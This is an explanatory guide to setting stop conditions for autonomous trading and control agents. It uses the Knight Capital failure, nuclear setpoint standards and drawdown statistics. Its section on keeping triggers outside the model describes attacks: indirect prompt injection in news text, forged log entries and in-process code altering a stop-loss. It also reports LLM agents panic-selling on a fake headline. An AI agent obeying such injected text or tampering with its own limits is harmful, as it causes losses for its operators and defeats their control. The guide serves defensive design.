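# Setting automatic stop conditions for autonomous trading and control agents

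## What an automatic stop condition is and why it is hard to set

An automatic stop condition is a rule, fixed in advance, that halts software when a measured quantity crosses a limit, without waiting for a person to decide. Operators attach these rules to agents, which are programs that choose and carry out a sequence of actions without a person approving each one. Some agents trade shares or currencies, while control agents operate physical equipment, such as cooling, power or process plant. Traders call some of these rules stop-losses, and plant engineers call theirs trips. The general term is termination trigger, or trigger for short. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing which quantity to watch, where to set the limit, and what should happen once the agent has crossed it.

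On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent unintended orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. The firm's order router had no working trigger to stop it automatically, and the firm lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The account comes from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

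Knight's router split a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. For a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote new router code and reused an old flag to switch it on. That flag had once activated a function named Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, so on the eighth the flag still activated Power Peg. Power Peg had originally counted the shares executed and stopped when the parent order was full, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not retest. As a result, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled.

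The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. The $10 million a minute is an average, because the SEC gives Knight's final realised loss on these positions, not how the loss changed through the morning.

Knight had both warnings and limits. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The unmatched trades accumulated in an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a gross position limit of $2 million, but no automated control enforced it. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the open on a monitoring tool called PMON, but PMON raised no alarms and did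 not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. A separate control capped the price of each order at 9.5 percent from the best market quote, but it did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the open.

The people at the screens had little chance to act before Knight passed its $2 million limit. If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions built up evenly over 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit within the first second.

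While the router kept trading, Knight's engineers looked for the fault and made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router.

The omission is odd because, according to the SEC, one of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight had also had an earlier failure in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally quoted prices from test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could fail in a similar way. It paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to block orders that would breach preset capital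 limits.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has five parts. It monitors a measured quantity and compares it with a threshold. The decision rule determines when the trigger fires, which may take one reading past the threshold or several in a row. The halting action is what then happens to the agent, and the reset is what must happen before the agent runs again. The table describes two invented triggers in full.

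| Part | Trading agent | Control agent for data-centre cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Account value, as the broker reports it every second | Air temperature at the server inlets, from three sensors |
| Threshold | 10% below the account's highest value so far | 32°C |
| Decision rule | Two consecutive readings past the threshold | Two of the three sensors above it for 60 seconds |
| Halting action | Cancel open orders and reject new ones | Hand the cooling to a fixed thermostat program |
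| Reset | A named risk manager signs a review | The shift engineer finds the cause and restores control |

The two halting actions differ because a trading agent can usually stop sending orders, while a hot server room still needs cooling after its agent stops.

Each of Knight's safeguards fell short of this list in some way. The 33 Account had a measured quantity and a threshold, but no action tied to them. The e-mails amounted to a measurement with no threshold. PMON's measurement degraded under heavy trading, when Knight needed it. The price cap was the most complete safeguard, since it could act on an order without a person, but it checked prices, and Power Peg's fault was the number of orders it sent. Orders at ordinary prices would have passed the cap even if it had applied.

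A missing or badly chosen part can disable a trigger. An operator auditing existing limits could write out all five parts of each one and look for blanks.

### Drawdown limits, anomaly thresholds and tripwires

Triggers come in three main kinds, which differ in what counts as evidence of failure. The examples below are invented, except the one from Knight.

A drawdown limit looks at accumulated harm. Drawdown is the fall of an account's value from its highest level so far, usually as a share of that level:

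drawdown = (highest value so far − current value) / highest value so far

If a trading agent takes an account from $100,000 to $120,000 and then down to $108,000, the drawdown is 12,000 / 120,000, or 10 percent, even though the account is still in profit. A 10 percent limit would stop the agent at that point. For a control agent, the limit can apply to a physical reserve instead of an account value. The agent might draw on a tank of chilled water to get through a hot afternoon, and its operator might halt it once the water has fallen 40 percent below the day's highest level.

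An anomaly threshold fires when a measured quantity departs far enough from its normal pattern, whether or not anything has been lost yet. A trading agent that normally sends about 40 orders a minute and suddenly sends 400 would set one off. In a plant, the operator of a pump knows roughly how much power it draws at a given flow. A reading 15 percent above that level suggests that the agent is driving the pump badly or that the pump is failing, but it doesn't show which.

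A tripwire reacts the first time an event occurs that should never happen in approved operation. For a control agent, this could be a command to open a drain valve that operators keep shut whenever the plant is running. For a trading router, it could be a child order sent for a parent order that has already been filled. Knight's router sent several million such orders. The SEC criticised the firm for having no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this information to the router.

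A tripwire can stop an agent sooner than a drawdown limit can, but only if somebody has thought of the forbidden event beforehand. At Knight, a tripwire would have fired on the first surplus order, before any meaningful loss, whereas a drawdown limit fires only after money has been lost and depends on prompt valuation. But nobody at Knight had imagined Power Peg coming back. An anomaly threshold on the order rate would have required less foresight, and a drawdown limit less still, because it catches failures that nobody has named, provided they lose money slowly enough for it to act in time. This is the main reason for running all three on the same agent.

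### Two errors and a delay

A trigger can be wrong in two ways. A false halt, which engineers call a spurious trip, stops an agent that was working properly. A missed failure is one that no trigger stops in time, so a trigger that fires after the damage is done still counts as a miss. The detection delay is the time from when the failure starts to when the trigger fires. The faster an agent can do harm, the more damage a given delay allows. At Knight's average rate of loss, a one-minute delay would have cost about $10 million and a ten-minute delay about $100 million.

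Tightening a threshold reduces missed failures and shortens the delay, but causes more false halts. For example, suppose an operator counts a trading agent's orders in its busiest hour each day, 250 days a year. On healthy days the count averages 100, with a standard deviation (the usual spread around the average) of 20. A certain software fault raises the average to 160 without changing the standard deviation. The counts follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with or without the fault, and each day's count is independent of the others.

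| Halt if the count exceeds | False halts per year of healthy running | Chance of missing the fault on its first day | Average number of daily checks until the trigger fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 | 2% | 1.02 |
| 140 | 6 | 16% | 1.2 |
| 160 | 0.3 | 50% | 2 |

At a threshold of 160 orders, the trigger halts a healthy agent about once in three years but misses half of all faults on the day they begin. At 120, it catches nearly every fault on the first day but also halts a healthy agent most weeks. No threshold does well on both counts, because a busy healthy day and a quiet faulty day can produce the same number of orders.

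Whether a 2 percent or a 50 percent chance of missing a fault on a given day is tolerable depends on how much money the fault can lose that day. A trigger that takes two days on average may be fine if a bad day costs a few hundred dollars, but a 16 percent chance of missing the fault is alarming if one bad day can empty the account.

The illustration is also simpler than practice, since it assumes the operator knows both patterns. Real operators have many records of healthy running and few or none of the failure they fear, so the third and fourth columns are largely guesswork.

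Choosing a limit would have been easy in Knight's case, because its unwanted positions reached more than 3,000 times the limit on the account. At the even pace assumed earlier, a limit of $200 million, a hundred times the actual one, would still have triggered in under a minute and a half, with perhaps $14 million lost. Almost any limit would have worked if Knight had connected it to the router. Choosing a limit is harder when losses build slowly. A trading agent that has lost 10 percent over two months may be broken, or it may be following a sound strategy through a bad run, and it's often impossible to tell which from the account value alone.

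### Agents in the market in 2026

Until recently these were problems for professional firms. On 27 May 2026 the US retail broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its platform (InvestmentNews, *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*, 2026). The agents trade from a dedicated account holding a set amount of money, without a human approving each transaction. Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) attributes to Robinhood a figure of more than 150,000 by September.

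The sums are still small. On Robinhood's earnings call of 27 October, published in Chinese translation in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), chief executive Vlad Tenev said agentic accounts held over $250 million, against nearly $400 billion on the whole platform. That averages around $1,700 for each of the 150,000 accounts. Tenev also said customers could now run an agent inside Robinhood's own app, with no outside tool. This makes it easier for people who have never thought about stop conditions to start using one. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public.com and eToro among the brokers with related services.

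According to Pulse 2.0's *Robinhood Launches Agentic Trading And AI Credit Card*, which summarises Robinhood's launch materials, customers get a notification at every trade, a running view of profit and loss, and a way to disconnect the agent instantly. These features are useful, but each depends on the customer being awake and looking at a phone, whereas Knight's senior staff were already at work. Robinhood's companion product, a credit card for agents, lets customers set a monthly limit, which is closer to a trigger (Robinhood, 2026).

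Professional firms seem to be moving more slowly. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she expected that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). She also called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. She spoke of better governance and raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches, but did not call for firm-level triggers. Still, if nobody can approve each action, someone has to decide beforehand which actions or results will end the agent's run.

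Exchanges already pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast, but this may not protect an operator against faulty agents. Wang and Saxena measured how three large language models respond to a fake headline, found that all three sold their whole position, and built a simulated market of agents that behave the same way. With 400 agents, one headline crashed the market in every run. The standard US exchange pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs, while automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crash. The simulation is harsh, since every agent sells its entire holding in a single order within the same decision cycle, and real customers' agents would presumably be more varied. Even so, the exchange's pause responds to a share's price, not to whether a particular agent is working properly, which only the operator can measure.

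## Choose what to measure and keep the trigger outside the agent

An operator can choose better triggers by starting from the ways the agent could fail and working out, for each one, which signal moves first, where to read it, and how much time remains before the harm becomes serious. Profit and loss is the easiest quantity to attach a trigger to because every broker reports it, but for many failures it is one of the last to move. The table applies this method to five common failures, using rough illustrative times that an operator would replace with figures for their own market or plant.

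| Failure | Earliest signal | Where to read it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway orders | Orders sent per second | A counter at the connection to the broker | Seconds |
| Stale prices | Age of the latest price | Time stamps on the price feed, checked against a separate clock | Until the agent's next order |
| Slow loss of profitability | Worse purchase and sale prices, and less profit per trade, than in testing | The broker's trade confirmations | Weeks or months |
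| Excess exposure | Value of positions plus unfilled orders | The broker's position and order records | Until the next large price move |
| Plant variable leaving its range | Its rate of change, or a reading further upstream | A sensor that the agent does not use | Seconds to hours |

A person can deal with a strategy that fades over months, but runaway orders leave no time for that.

### Leading and lagging signals

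Order rate, exposure and rejected orders are leading signals, which can change before the account has lost much. Exposure is the value of the agent's open positions, and it should include unfilled orders. An agent with $400,000 of shares and $300,000 of open buy orders may hold $700,000 of shares a moment later. Rejected orders are easy to count. Brokers reject orders for lack of funds, impossible prices or unknown securities, so an agent that usually gets one rejection a day and suddenly gets thirty is probably working from wrong information about its account.

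Realised loss lags because a loss is realised only when the agent closes the position. If the agent buys 10,000 shares at $50 and the price drops to $45, the account has lost $50,000 in value but the realised loss is zero. An agent that sells its winners and keeps its losers can report a realised profit every day while the account shrinks. A loss trigger should therefore count unrealised losses as well. It will then react sooner, but it will also depend on price data for the open positions.

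How an operator adds up exposure also matters. Knight's $6.65 billion of unwanted positions was a gross figure, the sum of what it owned and what it owed. The net figure, the difference between the two, was only $350 million. If the two sides had been equal, net exposure would have been zero, and a trigger based on it would not have fired.

Leading signals don't measure harm directly, which makes false halts more likely. They also miss some behavior that should trigger a halt. The language models that Wang and Saxena tested sold a whole position in one order, which an order counter would record as a single ordinary event. An exposure measure would miss it too, because selling shares reduces exposure. A cap on the size of each order would catch it.

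In a plant, the leading signal is often a reading taken upstream of the part at risk. The refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a station that sprays water to cool high-pressure steam. If the spray fails, the temperature climbs quickly, and a pipe at the edge of the unit could get too hot. The proposed design triggers a trip instantly at 400°C and has to isolate the system before the pipe wall, which heats more slowly, reaches 280°C. The engineers simulated a total loss of spray water and estimated that the trip would take 15 to 60 seconds to act. They judged this fast enough, though an instrument engineer still had to confirm it.

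### When the valuation is wrong

A loss trigger calculates loss from the number of shares and a price, so an error in the price makes the calculated loss wrong too. Suppose an agent holds 20,000 shares that last traded at $50, and the price feed freezes while the market falls to $44. The account has lost $120,000, but the trigger registers no loss. Conversely, a single faulty quote of $5 would register as a loss of $900,000 and halt an agent that is working properly.

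The choice of price also matters when nothing is broken. If buyers are bidding $49 and sellers are asking $51, valuing 20,000 shares at the midpoint of $50 overstates what the agent could sell them for by $20,000. The gap between bid and ask is usually small for large companies' shares but can be wide for options, so an operator should value holdings at the price at which the agent could close them.

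The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) recommends measuring a condition directly, where practicable, instead of inferring it from other readings. For a trading agent, the broker's count of shares held is close to a direct measurement. A cap on that count keeps working when the price feed fails, so it is worth having alongside any loss limit.

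The loss limit needs a rule for doubtful prices. The simplest is to treat an old price as a failure and block the agent from opening new positions if the latest price is more than, say, five seconds old during trading hours. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a similar check in an agent for prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. Code outside the language model rejects any order based on out-of-date market data. A second price source guards against a single faulty quote, although two feeds that copy the same exchange can be wrong together.

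### From a tolerable loss to a threshold

An operator who can tolerate a loss of $500,000 should set the trigger below that amount, because the reading may be wrong and the agent keeps losing money until the halt takes effect. According to ISA (2000), the engineering society that publishes the US standard on setpoints (the values at which a trip should act), some nuclear plants decades ago chose setpoints equal to the licensed limit, which left no room for measurement error. Others placed the setpoint so near the end of an instrument's range that gradual drift carried it out of range, and the trip could no longer fire. A $350,000 loss trigger on a $300,000 account with no borrowing can't fire either, because the account can't lose that much.

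Reactor engineers choose a trip setpoint by working backwards from the harm. The IAEA guide starts with a safety limit, within which analysts have shown that the plant is safe. An analytical limit lies inside the safety limit to allow for equipment response time and differences between accidents. The trip setpoint lies further inside to allow for measurement error and drift. US rules require a setting at which automatic action corrects the problem before the plant exceeds the safety limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) describes one accepted way to comply, endorsing the 2018 edition of the ISA standard.

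For a loss trigger, the same reasoning gives:

threshold = tolerable loss − measurement error − (worst loss rate × time to halt)

Suppose the operator can tolerate a loss of $500,000, the agent can lose at most $40,000 a second, a halt takes 3 seconds, and the valuation may be wrong by up to $30,000. The agent can lose $120,000 during the halt, so the analytical limit is $380,000. Subtracting the valuation error puts the trigger at $350,000. In the worst case, the account has lost $380,000 when the measured loss reaches $350,000, and it loses another $120,000 before the agent stops.

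The table changes the speed of the loss and of the halt, and keeps the other figures.

| Worst loss rate | Time to halt | Loss during the halt | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 a second | 3 seconds | $120,000 | $350,000 |
| $40,000 a second | 8 seconds | $320,000 | $150,000 |
| $40,000 a second | 12 seconds | $480,000 | None: the sum is −$10,000 |
| $20,000 a second | 12 seconds | $240,000 | $230,000 |

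In the third row, no threshold protects the operator, who can only halt the agent faster, slow it down or accept a larger loss. Knight lost an average of roughly $170,000 a second, so even a halt that took three seconds would have used up the whole $500,000.

An operator can control the worst loss rate by limiting the agent's exposure. If a cap holds the agent's positions to $8 million and the price can move by 0.5 percent in a second, the agent can lose $40,000 a second, and halving the cap halves the rate. This calculation assumes that prices move in small steps, but a share can close at $50 and open the next morning at $40 without trading in between. No loss trigger can act in time in that case, so only the exposure cap limits the damage. To keep the loss from a 20 percent overnight fall within $500,000, the operator has to cap the position at $2.5 million.

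To work out how long a halt takes, process engineers add up the response times of the sensor, the logic and the valve or switch that carries out the action. The total has to be shorter than the process safety time, which Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, counts from the trip point to the moment of harm. PTQ also includes the time taken to reach the trip point. Dearden's definition suits trading better, because an operator seldom knows when a fault began. If a trigger reads the account once a second and needs two consecutive readings past the threshold, it can take almost two seconds to fire, because a loss may cross the threshold just after a reading. If cancelling the orders takes another second, the total is almost three seconds.

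Planning for a three-second response leaves no margin if the response slows. A common rule of thumb in process plants is to keep the response time below half the process safety time. Here that means planning for six seconds, which lowers the threshold to $230,000. Dearden finds the rule somewhat arbitrary because it doesn't account for how quickly a given piece of equipment slows down. Over ten years, it allows for about 7 percent compound slowing a year, which is a lot for an electrical switch and may be too little for a valve that clogs. He would estimate the slowing from experience and then test for it.

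Software slows mostly under load. The IAEA guide recommends that digital systems meet their required response times under all possible data loads. Knight's PMON monitor would have failed that requirement. An operator should therefore time the whole halt in a busy market or a simulation of one, and repeat the test after adding agents or accounts. The formula also assumes that losses end once the halt takes effect. If the halt only blocks new orders, existing positions can keep losing money, and the operator has to subtract an allowance for those losses too.

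A setpoint is a fixed number, but the true loss at which the trigger fires varies with the error in each reading. An earlier draft of the guide, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), therefore treats the actual trip point as a random variable. The NRC says the current standard requires engineers to estimate each random error with 95 percent confidence that the estimate covers 95 percent of cases.

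Suppose an operator compares the trigger's valuation with the prices at which the agent closed its positions on 30 occasions. The errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $13,500. If only errors in one direction matter, standard statistical tables give a multiplier of 2.22 for 30 observations, which makes the allowance $30,000. With ten observations, the multiplier is 2.91 and the allowance rises to $39,000, because a smaller sample is weaker evidence.

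But data from thirty calm days are a poor guide to a crash, when prices are least reliable. Where there is too little data for statistics, the standard calls for a bounding estimate with a documented basis. That seems better for most trading agents, since few operators have records of their valuation errors in a crisis.

The same subtraction works for a control agent. Suppose a data centre's servers tolerate inlet air up to 38°C, the sensors may read 1°C too low, and the air warms by up to 2°C a minute when cooling fails. If the trigger takes 60 seconds to confirm the reading and the backup thermostat takes another 60 seconds to restore cold air, the air could warm by 4°C in the meantime. The threshold can therefore be no higher than 38 − 1 − 4 = 33°C. The 32°C threshold in the earlier cooling example would leave a margin of 1°C.

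### Why the trigger must not depend on the agent's model

An agent's language model can be too slow to enforce a loss limit written into its instructions. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, an open-source framework with more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. In its fastest configuration, it took a median of over 240 seconds to reach a decision across five runs. An agent losing $40,000 a second would lose $9.6 million in 240 seconds, and the prices it reasoned from would be four minutes old by the end.

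Independence would matter even if the model became faster, because one fault can disable both the agent and its trigger. The IAEA guide addresses this danger in reactors, where a control system runs the plant and a separate protection system can override it. An event that makes the control system act wrongly should not prevent the protection system from working. A common precaution is to give each system its own instruments. If a trading agent and its trigger both rely on the same false price, the agent makes a bad trade and the trigger doesn't stop it.

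The agent's own records are no safer. TradingAgents adds text written by the model to a log of past decisions, and the model can reproduce the marker that separates the entries. Wang and Saxena point out that malicious text in the agent's inputs could therefore lead to a forged past decision in the log. A trigger that added up trades from such a log would count the forgeries. The trigger should get positions, cash and completed trades from the broker.

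Outside text can also override the limit. An attacker can hide instructions in a news story or web page that the agent reads, a technique called indirect prompt injection. In one set of published tests that Wang and Saxena cite, it succeeded in 10.7 to 29.6 percent of cases against three recent models. Those tests used general-purpose agents, so the rate for a particular trading agent could differ. Even without an attacker, prompts alone cannot prevent strategies with rare but very large losses, concludes *LiveOption* (2026), a study of language models trading options. It recommends checking every order in separate code before execution, because a single unrestricted option position can lose more than the whole budget.

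Putting the trigger in a separate function of the same program is not enough to keep it outside the agent. ContestTrade, another academic framework, runs Python code from the model's reply inside its own process, where that code could in principle alter a stop-loss stored in the same memory. It is safer to run the trigger as a separate program, under a separate user account, and give only that program the broker password. The agent can then propose orders but cannot send them to the broker itself. The agent should also be unable to change the thresholds. In reactors, the IAEA guide treats any device that can change a setpoint during operation as part of the protection system.

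Fixed rules don't account for context, whereas a model might detect that a large order is a sensible hedge or that an ordinary-looking one is a mistake. An operator can use the model's judgement to block orders without letting it override the rules. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a study of options-trading agents, describes a design in which an order must pass ten checks in ordinary code before the program calls the language model. The model can then veto the order, but it can't approve one that the code has rejected. The drawback is that the code may still reject a sensible hedge.

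### What Wang and Saxena found in released code

Most published agents lack this separation. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic trading schemes, seven of which had usable official code. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss, a position cap or a drawdown limit outside the language model. Stop-loss values appear in the code of only two. In TradingAgents, the value is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report, and in FinAgent, it is part of a strategy that the program never calls.

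They read the code without running it. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rated each release three times against a fixed list of criteria and cited the file and line for every judgement. The three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings, and a separate reading of the cited lines settled the other seven. The model's input included the ratings of the published papers, which may have influenced its own. But a simple text-matching program also checked the code that handles orders and risk limits, so the finding on missing limits doesn't depend on the model alone.

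The papers are an unreliable guide to the code, and someone who chose QuantAgent or FinMem for its published safeguards would not get them. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its release contains neither. FinMem has a risk-averse mode, but it is inactive in the released program.

None of the seven releases contains a live order path, meaning code that sends orders to a broker. They are research prototypes that produce trading decisions or run tests on past prices, so a hard limit would have had no real orders to block. Even in simulation, order handling often goes unreported. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 trading systems and found that 47 specified how orders were executed. The audit therefore shows that anyone who connects one of these releases to a brokerage account has to build the limits as well as the connection, but it doesn't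 show that firms trade without limits.

Some builders already keep the trigger outside the agent. The agent in *Beyond Forecasting* passes every order through code that caps the size of the trade, the total exposure and the exposure to any one event, and that blocks new positions after a set drawdown. *AllPath* (2026) describes a deployed trading agent whose orders all pass through similar code, which limits order value and the number of trades per day. Its value limits never block an order that closes an option position, because a limit that trapped the operator in a losing position would itself be a hazard. Both accounts are descriptions by the systems' own builders, which are weaker evidence than tests would be.

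An operator can run that test before committing money. They switch off the model, connect the system to a practice account, and test each limit with an order that breaches it. Then they freeze the price feed and submit another order. If any of these orders reaches the broker, the checks have a gap.

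## Set the drawdown limit

The loosest acceptable limit is the tolerable loss minus the measurement error and the loss during a halt. That limit may still be tight enough to stop a working agent, because any agent that makes money over several years will also lose money for weeks or months at a time. The operator therefore needs to know how large a working agent's drawdowns normally are before choosing a number.

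### Measuring the fall

An operator can state a drawdown as a percentage of the peak or in dollars, as M(t) − V(t), where V(t) is the account's value at time t and M(t) is its highest value so far. A drawdown's length is the time since the peak, and the maximum drawdown over a period is the largest drawdown in that period. If an account peaked at $120,000 a month ago, fell as low as $102,000 and is now at $105,000, the drawdown is 12.5 percent, its length is one month and the maximum drawdown is 15 percent.

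Deposits and withdrawals can make these figures meaningless. For *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, Peng (2026) searched the public records of Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange where people copy the trades of successful accounts. The search was for accounts that had dropped more than 70 percent from their peak without a prompt recovery, and 65 percent of the apparent collapses were withdrawals. An owner who takes $20,000 out of a $120,000 account will likewise trigger a 10 percent limit even though the agent has lost nothing, and a deposit can hide a real loss.

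Investment funds avoid counting withdrawals as losses by dividing the account into units. If an account holds 1,000 units worth $120 each, a withdrawal cancels some units and leaves the rest worth $120 each, so the operator can apply the drawdown limit to the unit price. Resetting the peak to the balance left after a withdrawal is simpler, but it also erases any drawdown the agent was already in.

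### Fixed, trailing and daily limits

An operator can measure a loss from the starting value, from the peak or from the previous day's close. Suppose an account starts at $100,000 and has three limits. The fixed limit fires when the account falls 10 percent below its starting value, the trailing limit when it falls 10 percent below its peak, and the daily limit when it falls 4 percent below the previous day's close. The closing values below are invented.

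| Day | Account value | Change on the day | Below the peak | Below the start | Limit that fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $106,000 | +6.0% | 0% | – | |
| 2 | $112,000 | +5.7% | 0% | – | |
| 3 | $107,000 | −4.5% | 4.5% | – | Daily |
| 4 | $104,000 | −2.8% | 7.1% | – | |
| 5 | $100,500 | −3.4% | 10.3% | – | Trailing |
| 6 | $97,000 | −3.5% | 13.4% | 3.0% | |
| 7 | $93,500 | −3.6% | 16.5% | 6.5% | |
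| 8 | $89,900 | −3.9% | 19.7% | 10.1% | Fixed |

The account has fallen $5,000 from its peak when the daily limit fires, $11,500 when the trailing limit fires and $22,100 when the fixed limit fires. If the account had fallen from the first day, the fixed and trailing limits would have fired at the same time, because the starting value would also have been the peak.

A fixed limit becomes looser as profits build up. Once this account reaches $200,000, a halt at $90,000 allows a drawdown of 55 percent. A daily limit resets every morning, so an agent that loses 3 percent a day never breaches a 4 percent limit but loses half its account in 23 trading days. A trailing limit prevents both problems, but it halts healthy agents more often than a fixed limit of the same size.

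### Capping a loss and detecting a broken strategy

A drawdown limit can cap losses and detect that a strategy has stopped working. Detection is harder because a sound strategy can also have a run of losses.

Peng's data support using a limit as a cap. For 2,477 accounts that collapsed through trading losses, Peng compared when each account first fell 10 percent below its peak with when the trader's conduct clearly deteriorated, for example through unusually heavy borrowing. Conduct deteriorated first in only 9 percent of cases, and in 69 percent it never clearly deteriorated. A plain 10 percent trailing limit would therefore have fired at least as early as a stop based on conduct in about nine cases out of ten. Peng does not report how often the same limit would have halted accounts that never collapsed, or the prices at which people copying the trades could have exited.

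The cap fails if the price jumps past it, as it can overnight. *On Control of Drawdown* (2026) takes a different approach and turns the limit into a rule for position size. It proves a necessary and sufficient condition for keeping an account inside its drawdown limit under every return in an assumed range. For an agent that buys a single asset, the idea comes down to a short formula:

largest position = (account value − value at which the limit fires) / worst fall in one step

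With a peak of $100,000, a 10 percent limit and an assumed worst overnight fall of 20 percent, the agent may hold at most $10,000 / 0.2 = $50,000. If the account drops to $94,000, the maximum drops to $20,000. The account can't breach its limit unless the price falls by more than the assumed 20 percent. However, an agent near its limit trades so little that it can hardly earn its losses back.

### How far a working agent falls

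The Sharpe ratio is an agent's average yearly return above the risk-free rate, divided by its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly return. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10 percent earns an average of 10 percent a year above the risk-free rate. Its monthly return averages about 0.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percent, so it loses money in nearly four months out of ten.

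Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, worked out how deep and how long such losing spells can be. The three worked at Capital Fund Management, an investment firm in Paris. They model profit as Brownian motion with drift, a random path whose changes are independent and normally distributed around a steady upward trend:

change in profit = μ dt + σ dW

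Here μ is the average yearly profit, σ is the yearly volatility, dt is a short interval of time and dW is a random change with variance dt. They measure profit in units of yearly volatility, which makes σ equal to 1 and μ equal to the Sharpe ratio. Then they take the drawdown in progress at the end of a ten-year record and ask what depth and what length it exceeds only 5 percent of the time. Close approximations are:

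5% depth = 1.50 / Sharpe ratio, in yearly volatilities

5% length = 2.14 / Sharpe ratio squared, in years

The powers come from comparing the trend with the noise. After t years, the trend has added μt and the typical random deviation is √t. The two are equal at t = 1/μ², where each is 1/μ. Before then, the typical deviation is larger than the trend, so a drawdown can easily continue.

At a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 10 percent volatility, there is a 5 percent chance that the drawdown is at least 15 percent deep. The length with the same chance is just over two years. A Sharpe ratio of 2 halves the depth and cuts the length to about six months, while a ratio of 0.5 raises the length to seven years. Rej and colleagues believe that managers and investors both tend to underestimate how long and deep an acceptable drawdown can be.

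When a drawdown exceeds its 5 percent depth, the agent may have been unlucky, its Sharpe ratio may be lower than the operator thought, or the model may understate drawdowns. The test can't distinguish bad luck from an overestimated Sharpe ratio, but the operator can use it to find the ratio at which the observed depth would be exactly a 5 percent event. For a drawdown of twice the yearly volatility, that ratio is 1.50 / 2 = 0.75. It is better to treat this as an upper bound than a best estimate, because a drawdown this deep is more likely at any lower ratio.

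The speed of the fall also matters. At a Sharpe ratio of 1.6, the 5 percent depth is about 0.95 yearly volatilities, and a drawdown that deep has very likely lasted at least two months. An agent that falls that far in a week probably has a fault or carries a risk that the model leaves out.

These values are easy to misuse as limits because they describe the drawdown on a single date, while a trigger is checked on every date and fires the first time the drawdown reaches the limit. In the same model, a limit of 1.50 times yearly volatility has roughly a 70 percent chance of firing within ten years on a healthy agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1.

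An operator setting a trailing limit needs the maximum drawdown over the whole period. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) estimates it by simulating many paths of the same model with one reading a day. Each cell below gives the median and then the 90th percentile, which one healthy agent in ten exceeds. Drawdowns are measured in units of one year's volatility.

| Sharpe ratio | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
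|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 / 1.57 | 1.23 / 2.11 | 1.78 / 2.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.77 / 1.32 | 1.01 / 1.68 | 1.37 / 2.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 / 1.13 | 0.86 / 1.39 | 1.12 / 1.70 |
| 2.0 | 0.60 / 0.97 | 0.75 / 1.15 | 0.96 / 1.40 |

(For a Sharpe ratio of 2 over two years, Landolfi's text gives 1.05 instead of 1.15, but the table fits the model better.)

Among healthy agents with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 10 percent volatility, half fall at least 7.7 percent from a peak in their first year, and one in ten falls at least 13.2 percent. These percentages are for agents that trade a constant stake. If they reinvest their profits, the 13.2 percent figure drops to 12.4 percent. A 10 percent limit would therefore halt between a tenth and a half of these agents within a year.

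An agent's expected maximum drawdown grows with time even if the agent doesn't change. *On the Maximum Drawdown of a Brownian Motion* (2004) shows that over long periods it grows with the logarithm of time for a profitable process, with the square root of time for one with no trend, and in proportion to time for a losing one. So in this model, a trailing limit will eventually halt every agent, however good it is.

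A profitable agent may never hit a fixed limit. The chance that the account ever falls L yearly volatilities below its starting value is e^(−2 × Sharpe ratio × L), or about 11 percent for a Sharpe ratio of 1 and an L of 1.12. Landolfi's simulation gives a similar result, in which the 90th percentile of the largest loss below the start is 0.93 yearly volatilities after one year and 1.12 after five. An operator can therefore leave a fixed limit alone for years, but has to decide how long a healthy agent should run before it is likely to hit a trailing limit.

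### When returns don't follow the model

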